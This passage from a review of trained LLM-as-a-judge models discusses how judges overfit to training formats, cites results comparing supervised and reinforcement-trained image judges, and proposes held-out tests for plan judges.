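For the training labels, three models proposed scores, people revised the average, and GPT-5.5 rewrote people's notes as explanations. People may leave a plausible score unchanged even when they would have chosen a different one themselves. But the test labels came from people, and the trained judge agreed with those labels better than any of the three models did, so it had evidently learned more than it could have from any one of them.

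### When the format changes

A trained judge may learn the format of its training examples instead of the criterion. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested this with judges of images in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-30B to answer yes or no about single images, then asked each to choose between two images. They used supervised training for one version and reinforcement learning for the other, MT-RL-Judge, which they rewarded for answering correctly and for giving reasons first.

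The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible answers.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised | MT-RL-Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, single images | 72.8 | 89.5 | 85.2 |
| Safety, choosing between two | 73.1 | 49.4 | 82.2 |
| Match with text, single images | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Match with text, choosing between two | 59.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 |

Supervised training produced the better judge of safety in single images, but on pairs that judge did much worse than the untrained model. Someone who tested only single images, the familiar format, would have chosen the wrong judge. The pairs came from another dataset, so the change of format may not explain the whole drop. MT-RL-Judge kept its advantage on safety, but it gained only about one point on matching pairs of images with text.

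*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about earlier judges of text. Different models fine-tuned on the same data gave verdicts closer to each other's than to GPT-4's. The study describes these models as classifiers for one task, overfitted to their training data.

Training can also fail on familiar examples if the model can't detect the relevant facts. For example, PathEval's fine-tuned model stayed near chance when given only maps.

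### Does training improve agreement with people about plans?

It can, but none of these studies trained a judge on human ratings of one kind of plan and tested it on another. The table shows each judge's training data and whether anyone compared its judgments with people's.

| Judge | What it judges | Source of the training labels | Comparison with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Wide-Horizon Thinking* | Travel plans | Simulated travellers | None reported for the judge |
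| Zhou and colleagues | Travel plans | Preference pairs of unstated origin | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Travel plans | Matching and similar requests | 100 plans |
| Li and colleagues | Next steps | Search results checked against known answers | None, but success on tasks rose |
| Saha and colleagues | Answers | Altered requests and checked maths answers | Only through general benchmarks |
| Ma and colleagues | Robot videos | Model scores revised by people | 800 videos |
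| Wu and colleagues | Images | Human labels | Public test sets |

Non-human labels can be as good as human ones, or better, since known answers and real results can show whether a step works. But a judge trained on non-human labels should be tested on whether it predicts results, and calling it aligned with human preferences would be misleading.

A proper test of the judge would hold back a whole kind of plan from training. For example, developers could train the judge on itineraries and recipes, then test it on household robot plans with new human ratings. The test should also include plans from a planner that wrote none of the training plans, and it should cover both scoring and comparison if the judge will do both. If similar plans appear in both training and testing, the result will mostly show how well the judge handles plans like those it was trained on.

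A fair test would also compare the trained judge with the original model, after giving the original a careful rubric and correcting its scores with some of the same human labels. If fine-tuning adds little beyond these steps, the original model is the better choice, because developers can change its rubric without retraining it. Both judges should also score the corrupted plans described earlier.
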